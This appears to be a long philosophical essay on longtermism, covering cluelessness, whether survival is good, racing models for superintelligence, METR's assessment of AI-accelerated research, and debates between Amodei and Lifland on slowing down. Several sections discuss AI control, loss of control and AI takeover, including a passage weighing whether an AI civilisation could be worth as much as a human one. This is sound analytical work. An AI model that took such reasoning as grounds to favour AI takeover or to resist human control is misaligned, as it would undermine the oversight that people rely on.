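Greaves calls our situation complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The nets save children, which may make the population larger. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and findings differ in the studies Mogensen reviews on how far parents have fewer children when fewer die. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't cancel them out.

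The pathogen treaty is a similar case. It would stop some dangerous experiments, but it might also push others into secret military laboratories that no inspector visits. Suppose that it lowers the chance of extinction this decade by 0.1 percentage points if it works and raises it by 0.3 points if it backfires. If *q* is the chance that it backfires, the expected gain in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points, is

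$$0.1(1-q) - 0.3q = 0.1 - 0.4q$$

The treaty helps if *q* is below 25% and does harm if *q* is above 25%, so someone who settles on 20% should support the treaty and someone who settles on 30% should oppose it. But the evidence may not justify settling on either figure. Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person would then hold a set of probabilities, known as imprecise probabilities, that includes every value the evidence leaves open. If the evidence leaves open every value from 10% to 40%, the treaty's effect ranges from a gain of 0.06 points to a loss of 0.06 points.

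Mogensen considers a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible probability. By this rule, the treaty is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as having no treaty, so the foundation may choose either. Mogensen's own example compares bednets, which save a child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special day. Because a tiny change in the risk of extinction would outweigh both benefits, and nobody knows which donation would reduce that risk, maximality permits giving to Make-A-Wish.

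Mogensen doubts that it helps to fund work on preventing extinction directly, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim and little prospect of getting any. One of his examples is that spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology could also give ideas to someone who wants to misuse it. He says the same of attempts to change civilisation's long-term course, since their results take too long for anyone to observe. Mogensen doesn't insist that maximality is correct, and he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how little we know.

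Maximality has odd results of its own. Suppose the admissible chances of rain tomorrow run from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, yet maximality permits refusing each. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* adds that probabilities become less reasonable gradually, so no sharp line separates those that belong in the set from those that don't. In the treaty example, if the highest admissible value of *q* is 24%, the treaty is better than nothing, but if it is 26%, the foundation has no reason to prefer it. It is hard to believe that the verdict on the treaty should depend on where somebody draws such a blurry line.

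The treaty's backers can also try to narrow the range for *q* by looking at how governments responded to earlier weapons treaties and whether signatories open their military sites to inspectors. If this evidence narrows *q* to between 10% and 20%, the treaty raises humanity's chance of survival on every admissible probability. The backers of the values campaign have no such evidence to collect about the year 3000. If they start out putting the chance of a backlash between 20% and 70%, they will probably still do so after ten years of work.

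### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that the foundation's staff know the main ways in which the treaty could help or backfire. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they don't know this when the whole future is considered. Unawareness means that some possibilities haven't occurred to us and that we understand others, such as "humans settle space", only vaguely. DiGiovanni groups the possibilities we haven't thought of into a "catch-all" and argues that we can't tell from our evidence how good or bad it is. We also can't treat the possibilities we know about as a fair sample, because we tend to think of whatever interests us or our friends.

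DiGiovanni thinks a project to prevent a disaster has to pass two tests. Avoiding the disaster must be better than letting it happen, and the project must make the disaster less likely without causing something worse. He applies these tests to AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they don't share people's goals. The work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it could also make companies complacent, or affect the race between countries in a way that leads to war with new weapons.

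In one of his examples, the work lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. A future under the AI systems is worth 0.1, a future under benevolent humans is worth 0.6, and the catch-all is worth −0.2. If the whole 0.2 points goes to benevolent humans, the work gains 0.001. If four fifths of it goes to the catch-all, the work loses about 0.0003. DiGiovanni made these figures up, and his point is that the evidence doesn't favour either version. (He also thinks it unclear whether a human future would be better than an AI one, which is a particular problem for work on AI.)

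It is no easier to tell whether steering the distant future directly would help or harm. DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may be conscious). The campaign might prevent terrible cruelty, or it might make people so sympathetic to AI systems that a hostile one could take over more easily. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives us no reason to choose any of these projects over doing nothing.

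Greaves and MacAskill had already considered unawareness in their defence of strong longtermism. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future and, knowing nothing of the coming scientific revolution, might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They accept that we may be making mistakes as large, but they don't think this requires a new theory. People can add "everything I haven't thought of" to their list of possibilities, give it a probability, and choose sensibly given what they know. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that people who are merely uncertain can describe the outcomes they are weighing, but nobody can describe outcomes they haven't thought of.

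Greaves and MacAskill also deny that any reasonable set of probabilities would make AI safety work worth as little as 0.001 lives per $100. To get a figure that low, someone would have to expect only 100 trillion future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would cut that risk by only one part in 100,000. They admit that including these numbers in a set is less clearly unreasonable than relying on them alone. But the calculation doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because every number in it is positive, so lowering them can shrink the benefit but can't turn it into harm.

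DiGiovanni's argument drew enough interest that the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness critiques week* in August 2026. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes what may be the best objection, that a difficult question isn't necessarily hopeless. We are clueless in DiGiovanni's sense only if we couldn't form any reasonable expectation however carefully we investigated, and it is much too early to conclude that. DiGiovanni himself trusts people's judgement where they understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases. Biologists' judgement about laboratory accidents over the next ten years may meet that standard, but their judgement about a treaty's total effect on the universe clearly doesn't, and longtermists say they care about the total effect.

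### Whether survival is good

Even a treaty that was certain to lower the risk of extinction would help the long-term future only if that future were good on balance. If a surviving future is worth −20 in the formula from the first section, a treaty that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 90.9% lowers expected value by 0.18. A reform that raises the value of the surviving future from −20 to −19 still adds 0.9. Reformers therefore need to know only that their change is an improvement, while people preventing extinction need to know that the future as a whole would be better than no future.

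In an essay for The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel gives two arguments for catastrophe. He endorses neither but wants to show that anyone can reach shocking conclusions with longtermist reasoning.

In his dolphin argument, he supposes that humanity is bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years. He values Earth at *X* a year with people and other thriving species, and at *X*/100 a year without people. If people destroy themselves violently, they will also wipe out many other species, perhaps including dolphins, leaving a planet worth *X*/200 a year. Over a billion years, the violent ending gives a total of about 5 million *X*, compared with 10 million *X* if people peacefully stopped having children now.

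On these figures, a chance of just over 0.5% that humanity would last the full billion years is enough to reverse the result. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that dolphins' descendants might build a happy civilisation without dangerous technology, and he would bet on them lasting longer than us. His answer depends on whether something would replace humanity and how good it would be. A nuclear war might also kill the dolphins, but a pathogen that infects only people would not, so on Schwitzgebel's assumptions the pathogen treaty could do harm while a treaty against nuclear weapons did good.

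His other argument is that a nuclear war might teach people to be careful. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

This argument is much easier to answer than the dolphin argument. The survivors' extra caution makes up for the initial 5% risk only if it lasts more than 5,000 years, about as long as recorded history, and nobody has evidence of a lesson lasting that long. If the survivors forgot the lesson after a thousand years, the war would leave humanity less likely to survive. It would also kill an enormous number of people.

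A more serious problem is that survival might spread suffering. People already keep tens of billions of animals in factory farms. Settlers could take such farms to other planets, or run vast numbers of conscious digital minds in miserable conditions because it was cheap. Such a future might be worse than an empty universe, even if it contained more happy people than have ever lived.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that lives are on average well worth living. They cite several writers who take the opposite possibility seriously, but reply that strong longtermism would still hold if it were true. In the AI scenarios they describe, a large civilisation will exist either way, so longtermists could work to make it less bad. That may be true, but this defence of longtermism gives up premise 4 and relies on trying to improve the future instead. They also admit that on some moral views extinction isn't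 bad in itself, since people who never exist can't be worse off. On those views, the treaty would still be good for people alive today, but the trillions who might follow would add little to the case for it.

MacAskill gives a reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future*. People often try to create good things because they are good, but very few create suffering for its own sake. Most suffering is a side effect of something people want, such as cheap meat, and better technology could let them have it without the suffering. This is only weak support for expecting the future to be worth having, because side effects can be enormous and people may not care enough to prevent them.

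### Leaving the choice to successors

Another reply, the option-value argument, is that we needn't decide now whether the future will be good. If humanity survives, later people will know more and can change course if things are going badly. On this view, survival is worth more because it keeps choices open that extinction would permanently close.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future will be worth 100 and a 40% chance that it will be worth −200. Its expected value is −20. Now let *s* be the chance that, in a bad future, people notice and end whatever is causing the harm early enough to bring its value up to zero. The expected value becomes

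$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200(1-s) = -20 + 80s$$

and survival is worth having if *s* is above 25%. If they could repair the future completely, so that it was worth 100 after all, one chance in six would be enough. So the option-value argument can justify prevention even for someone fairly pessimistic, provided that successors are likely to use the option.

To use it, successors would have to be free to change course, know that something was wrong, and care enough to act. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, *s* is about 34% and survival is worth having. If each has a 60% chance, *s* is about 22%, which is too low for survival to be worth having unless successors can repair the future as well as stop the harm.

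Even 60% may be too high, because these have to be probabilities in the futures that go badly. Kind and well-informed successors are less likely in those futures, which are likely to be bad because one of the conditions fails. People living under a permanent tyranny would not be free to change it, and settlers spread across thousands of stars might be unable to stop one another. If nobody could tell which digital minds were conscious, people could cause terrible suffering without knowing it. Slave owners in the Caribbean were free and could see what they were doing, but they were making money from it.

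Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest funding research or saving money until someone finds a better way to help the far future. This too works only if later governments or philanthropists pay attention to the research and don't misuse the money. DiGiovanni adds that better information might not be enough, because later researchers might find a project that clearly beats doing nothing but be unable to show that it beats what they would have done without the research.

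The option-value argument is still a good reason not to welcome extinction just because the future looks doubtful. But it makes the value of preventing extinction depend on the character of later societies, which reformers are trying to improve. Someone who relies on the argument has as much reason to protect free debate and the ability to reverse bad decisions as to stop pandemics.

### How much of the difference is left

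If DiGiovanni is right, premise 4 fails, and so does the corresponding claim about any attempt to steer the future. Prevention would then have no advantage as a way of improving the whole future. He thinks people could still be guided by honesty, compassion or other values, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also discusses setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest, which he thinks would arguably favour causes that help people soon.

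Prevention would do much better than steering under that approach. In the treaty example, once evidence has narrowed the chance of backfire to between 10% and 20%, the treaty reduces the chance of extinction this decade by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves between 1.6 million and 4.8 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later, while a campaign aimed at the year 3000 saves none of them. This is a reason to fund the treaty, but not a longtermist one, because it counts only people alive today.

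For people who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion and think the future will probably be good, the original asymmetry mostly holds, because it is easier to find out whether the treaty will backfire than whether the campaign will.

The asymmetry is much weaker for people who can't tell whether the future will be good. They may be confident that the treaty would work and still not know whether to want it. They can be surer that some attempts at steering aim at an improvement, because almost everyone agrees that a future with less torture or tyranny would be better, whether or not it would be good overall. But they usually lack a method of steering that they can expect to work.

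## The race to build superintelligence as a test case

Premise 5 is that we can identify points at which to act on present dangers. The pathogen treaty, an invented example, fits this premise well. The race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, is a harder test. Only a few companies and countries could win it, and they need enormous buildings full of specialised chips, so there ought to be places to intervene. But the effect of intervening is less clear, because slowing one competitor may help another.

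### How competition raises the risk

Suppose two companies are each about to train a very powerful AI system, and each could spend another six months on safety tests. Neither falls behind if both do the tests, but a company that does them alone will probably lose the race. Each may therefore skip the tests, even though both would prefer that both did them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if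 *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They start with a safety level of 0.8 and an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8 to it and a loss nothing, so the cut gains about 0.008. The cost is that its AI is one point less likely to work in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is 0.005. So it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. With *n* teams, they stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

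$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Here that means a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Each developer has a 25% chance of building an AI that works, but each would have had a 50% chance if both had taken every precaution. Neither can improve its chances by being more careful alone. If one returned to complete safety while the other stayed at 0.5, its chance of success would fall to 12.5%, because it would usually lose the race.

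More information increases the danger. If each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak one takes big risks to try to catch up, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds. The chance is the same if each also knows its rival's capability. The stronger developer then always wins, but it can take only as much care as its lead allows, because its rival could otherwise overtake it by being more reckless. The table gives the chance of disaster in this example and three variations, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

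| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Doubling *µ* makes capability matter more and reckless shortcuts matter less, but this depends mostly on the technology. People have more influence over enmity and the number of teams. The paper suggests building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. (There is one exception. If capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.)

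So the model supports premise 5, though its percentages aren't forecasts. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. If nobody yet knows how to make ASI safe at any speed, friendlier rivals would still face a serious risk, and would only be more willing to wait until someone found out how.

### War, loss of control and concentrated power

Armstrong and colleagues assume there will be a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether a country should enter one. They reply to people who want the United States to build ASI before China does, and who make two assumptions. One is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments are well informed, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept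 both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

The most immediate danger is war. A country that expects to be helpless once its rival builds ASI has a strong reason to attack before then. It might bomb data centres and chip factories, or sabotage them with cyberattacks, and hope the war stays limited. In one war game about such a race, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

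A racing country might avoid this in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not realise what ASI could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no reason to hurry. It might hide its project, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't help much either, because stopping rivals from stealing the research protects the country's lead but gives them more reason to attack.

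A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built, and an AI that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous to lose control of. AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly at that stage for others to catch up. Control methods that had worked on earlier systems might then fail, leaving developers very little time to find new ones. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, and coming second would be much less frightening.

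Even if the winning country kept control of its system, the result might be bad for its citizens. A few people in a company, a government project or the security services would control the system, and they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could carry out a coup, and might then use AI to enforce their rules indefinitely. Americans who want to race often say they are defending democracy against authoritarian governments, but a race makes it harder to guard against a coup at home, because the work has to be fast and secret.

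These arguments are a good answer to someone who wants to race for military reasons. They apply less to a company racing for customers, which needn't believe in a decisive military advantage. They also don't show that a government that understood the dangers would hold back. In an example from the paper, American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of ASI if they built it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They think China building it would be as bad for them as losing control of their own, whether or not China kept control. They would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. But an agreement that lowered the chance of China building ASI to 5% would change their minds.

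### When rivals have a reason to hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race to ASI is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. People often describe arms races instead as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one of two countries.

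| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

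That result depends on how bad racing is. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a country could expect 12 from racing while its rival held back, it would always race, and the two would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A president who was confident of controlling ASI and trusted the American government with it might expect the 12. Katzke and Futerman's argument for the 2 rests on the dangers of war, loss of control and coups, so an agreement may depend on leaders coming to believe in those dangers.

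The developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model do have an incentive to cheat, even on a rival that takes every precaution. They choose how carefully to build, rather than whether to build at all as the countries do, and being slightly less careful adds only a little risk but could win the race. So an agreement not to build ASI could be more stable than an agreement to build it carefully. It would also be easier to check, since a very large new data centre is easier to see than a shortened safety test.

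Still, arms control is rare, mainly because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets. Treaties tend to work when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian uses, and when neither armies nor economies rely on it much. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that an ASI project would be different because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy can depend on ASI before it exists.

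The distinction looks less clear now than it did in 2024. The companies closest to ASI sell their models to the public, so inspectors would have to distinguish work on the next system from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or needed fewer chips. An agreement would have to survive such changes for as long as ASI remained dangerous, and more countries might be able to cheat each year.

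### The race in late 2026

Developers now use AI to help build better AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, this could produce the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman worry about. The best public evidence on how fast this is happening is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

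METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from getting even faster over the next year. But the estimate of the speed-up is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. It is also unclear how far progress on tasks with definite answers carries over to messier work.

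OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for AI development to slow down, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how competitors could sincerely want a slower race and still keep racing.

Governments have done little to limit the pace of AI development. The United States and China have held talks about AI, but they haven't published an agreement that restricts how fast anyone may develop it. Some American states regulate developers. California requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will have similar rules from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws should help outsiders learn more about what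 companies are doing, but they don't limit how fast the companies can do it.

### What outsiders can check

The race to build superintelligence offers clear targets for intervention. Anyone can name the leading developers, and governments can find out where the big data centres are, who makes the chips and which countries buy them. No one could identify comparable targets for a campaign to improve values in the year 3000. But the danger from AI is harder to specify than the danger from a pathogen. Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, even though they had four months to debate it.

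Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slower progress would give work on preventing risks time to keep up. This is plausible, though only part of the mechanism is known. A company with fewer chips or a legal limit on training will develop its models more slowly, but nobody can show how much safer the extra time would make them. A year might be enough to solve the main problems of control, or researchers might spend it on methods that fail on more capable systems.

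Whether a slowdown would help at all depends on how rivals react. Suppose the leading developer has a 90% chance of building ASI first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its rival is more reckless and would have a 20% chance. The total risk is then 11%. If the leader slows down, it can cut its own risk to 6%, but the rival becomes likelier to win. With *q* as the chance that the rival wins, the total risk is now

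$$6(1-q) + 20q = 6 + 14q$$

per cent. The slowdown reduces the danger if *q* stays below about 36% and increases it if *q* goes higher. If *q* rises to 30%, the total risk falls to 10.2%, but if it rises to 40%, the total is 11.6%. Unlike the backers of the values campaign, people can at least collect evidence about *q*, for instance by comparing the two developers' models and counting their chips. But *q* also depends on what the rival decides to do next, which may be a secret or not yet settled.

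Some early signs of progress are easy for outsiders to see, such as whether a legislature has passed a law, a company has published the report it promised, or builders have started on a new data centre. It is much harder to see how close anyone is to ASI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a public report in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure of this in the private version. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator.

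Companies also keep their newest models to themselves for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. In a separate study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR found that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

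Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. In the two-developer example, the chance of disaster rose from a half to two thirds when the developers learned how capable they were. But secrecy also prevents regulators from judging the danger and rival governments from trusting each other. Developers could let outside evaluators see everything and publish only their conclusions, which is roughly what METR did. Readers then have to trust the evaluator and interpret conclusions that are less reassuring than they sound. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

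The race to build superintelligence passes the test of having a target and partly passes the tests of mechanism and early signs. Its main weakness is direction. The pathogen treaty did better on that test once its backers had looked at how governments responded to earlier treaties, but there is no earlier race to superintelligence to look at.

### Staying ahead or stopping

Amodei wants developers to slow down without stopping. He thinks a halt would deprive people of enormous benefits and might leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. If he is right, it matters that careful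 developers stay ahead.

Dario Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves and include a general requirement to pace development.

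Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this doesn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the American government should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have development resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

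They disagree mainly about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, although Amodei doesn't say so outright. The United States could slow down alone if it were a year ahead and the remaining safety work needed six months. If the work needed ten years, the United States would lose its lead long before finishing, so it would need China to slow down as well.

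They also differ over how much to risk on trusting China. A pause might persuade China to negotiate, or China might use the time to catch up. Continuing to build keeps the lead but may convince China that talks are a trick. Under the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assume, even a modest chance of Chinese restraint would justify holding back, if racing is as dangerous as they think. Someone more confident about safety would want much stronger evidence of Chinese restraint before holding back.

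The case for staying ahead is strongest for people who think a Chinese victory would be terrible. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, they have a high *e*, which also makes developers cut corners. Katzke and Futerman's point about coups lowers *e* a little, because an American victory looks less attractive if it could end American democracy too. In the model, when there are two developers who don't know anyone's capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely. So it would be worth finding out whether each side is exaggerating how bad the other's victory would be.

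Amodei and Lifland both want development to slow down, and evaluators with good access would be useful under either plan. The evaluators would tell an American regulator whether companies were keeping to a speed limit, and similar arrangements could help reassure China during a pause. Pushing for evaluators' access looks better than trying to change the pace of development itself, because people can support it without agreeing on how China would react to a slowdown.

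### Whether an AI takeover would end the future

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of civilisation against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Longtermists usually list it with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers that could destroy the future. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that a takeover is different because AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

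If so, preventing a takeover mostly changes who runs the future. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a takeover by *d*, a future under human control is worth *V*<sub>*H*</sub>, and a future under AI control is worth *V*<sub>*A*</sub>. The project's long-term value is

$$\text{gain} = d\,(V_H - V_A)$$

Suppose *d* is one percentage point and *V*<sub>*H*</sub> is 100. If the AI civilisation would be worthless, the project gains 1, the same as it would by preventing an extinction after which nobody replaced humanity. The project gains 0.5 if the AI civilisation would be worth 50, and loses 0.2 if it would be worth 120. Calculating the gain therefore requires some view about what AI systems would do with the world.

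Premise 3 includes the claim that most effects on the far future either fade or can't be predicted. Someone who applies this to the quality of every future civilisation can't also say that a takeover would predictably make the far future worse. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and he doesn't object to that. But he sees no strong reason to hold that view while having no opinion on whether lasting American dominance would be better than lasting Chinese dominance. Each judgement compares the quality of two civilisations that people alive today might help bring about.

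People who think that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade often take this as a reason to accept maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this view supports only a narrower rule, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. An AI civilisation would count as human-originating because humans built the first AI systems, so Max-PS would give no support to work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to have. That would be a large change of priorities, since alignment comes first in Ord's list in *The Precipice*.

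Maxipok avoids this result because Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential. A superintelligent AI might keep some humans alive, much as people keep giant pandas, and still create a future with almost no value. Under this definition, that would be an existential catastrophe. But whenever Maxipok's supporters count a takeover as a catastrophe, they are judging the quality of distant futures, because they have to decide that the AI's future would be worth far less than the one humans would have made.

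Max-PS would still give people some reason to oppose the race, because a nuclear war between the United States and China might end human civilisation before anyone had built a replacement. Loss of control to a civilisation-building AI wouldn't count against the race, and neither would a coup, since some civilisation would continue in both cases. Max-PS might even give people a reason to build ASI quickly if AI systems were likely to survive disasters that would kill humans. Few people who worry about AI would accept that conclusion, which suggests that they care about more than whether some civilisation survives.

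An AI civilisation might not last. Rival AI systems could destroy one another, or a single system could pursue some narrow goal and leave nothing anyone would call a civilisation. If a takeover has a 20% chance of leaving no lasting civilisation, then lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point lowers the risk of losing civilisation by 0.2 points. Alignment would then have some value under Max-PS, but only a fifth as much as preventing an equally likely disaster that was certain to end civilisation.

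A better reply is that the gap in value between human and AI futures may be much larger than the gaps between human ones. Without scales, we can tell that a horse is heavier than a dog, even if we can't tell which of two similar dogs is heavier. Human societies mostly contain people who love their children, dislike pain and enjoy one another's company. An AI that took over might care about none of this. If a human future is worth anything from 20 to 100 and an AI future is probably worth about 5, we can prefer the human one even if we can't rank American and Chinese dominance.

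MacAskill anticipates this reply and argues that human-directed futures also differ dramatically in value, including futures that are equally easy for us to imagine. A cruel dictator who ruled forever might create a world as bad as the one an uncaring AI would create, and perhaps a worse one. If so, anyone who can tell that an AI takeover would be bad can tell the same about a permanent dictatorship.

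I think the reply succeeds as a defence of alignment work, but at a price.

On this view, alignment work is acceptable again because people can sometimes compare distant futures, at least when the difference is extreme. The same reasoning makes it acceptable to work on preventing a permanent dictatorship, which longtermists would otherwise have to count as an attempt to steer the distant future. It doesn't extend to the campaign to improve values in the year 3000, whose backers can't point to a comparably large difference or to a way of bringing it about.

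People can also oppose a takeover because of what it might do to people alive now, without comparing distant futures. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation. This figure is the same whether or not the AI would go on to build something wonderful.

Anyone who relies on this reason also has to count how delay would harm the same people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about six million people would die because of a one-year delay. To save more people than that, the delay would have to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks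 the risk is several per cent could easily believe that it would, but someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand could not, since even eliminating it would save only 800,000 lives.

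## The case that the distant future can be steered now

Premise 3 gets much of its support from history. Empires fall, later governments repeal laws, and each generation rejects some of what its grandparents believed. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but denies that this shows it always will be, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot.

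The analogy shows only that wild movement can stop. MacAskill thinks it will stop because the things that keep societies changing may soon disappear. Rulers die, and they can't choose what the next generation will value. Mistakes, new inventions, natural disasters, rebels and foreign enemies upset their plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could remove most of these obstacles within decades.

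In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, from a critical series on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims in this part of the book contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity gives way to later rigidity. No society has yet become rigid for good, so history can't establish the last claim, and MacAskill has to rely on what future technology might do.

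### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions or even trillions of years. They say that a feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards because far fewer possibilities still have a real chance.

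Before a war, four constitutions might each have a 25% chance of governing the world in the long run. If the war raises one constitution's chance to 97% and leaves the others with 1% each, it has locked in the winner's constitution, even if the winner needs another century to impose it everywhere.

This definition of lock-in does not require change to be impossible. A dictator who could abolish the regime tomorrow but never will has locked it in as firmly as one who couldn't. A locked-in society may also keep changing, for example by repeating the same booms and busts forever.

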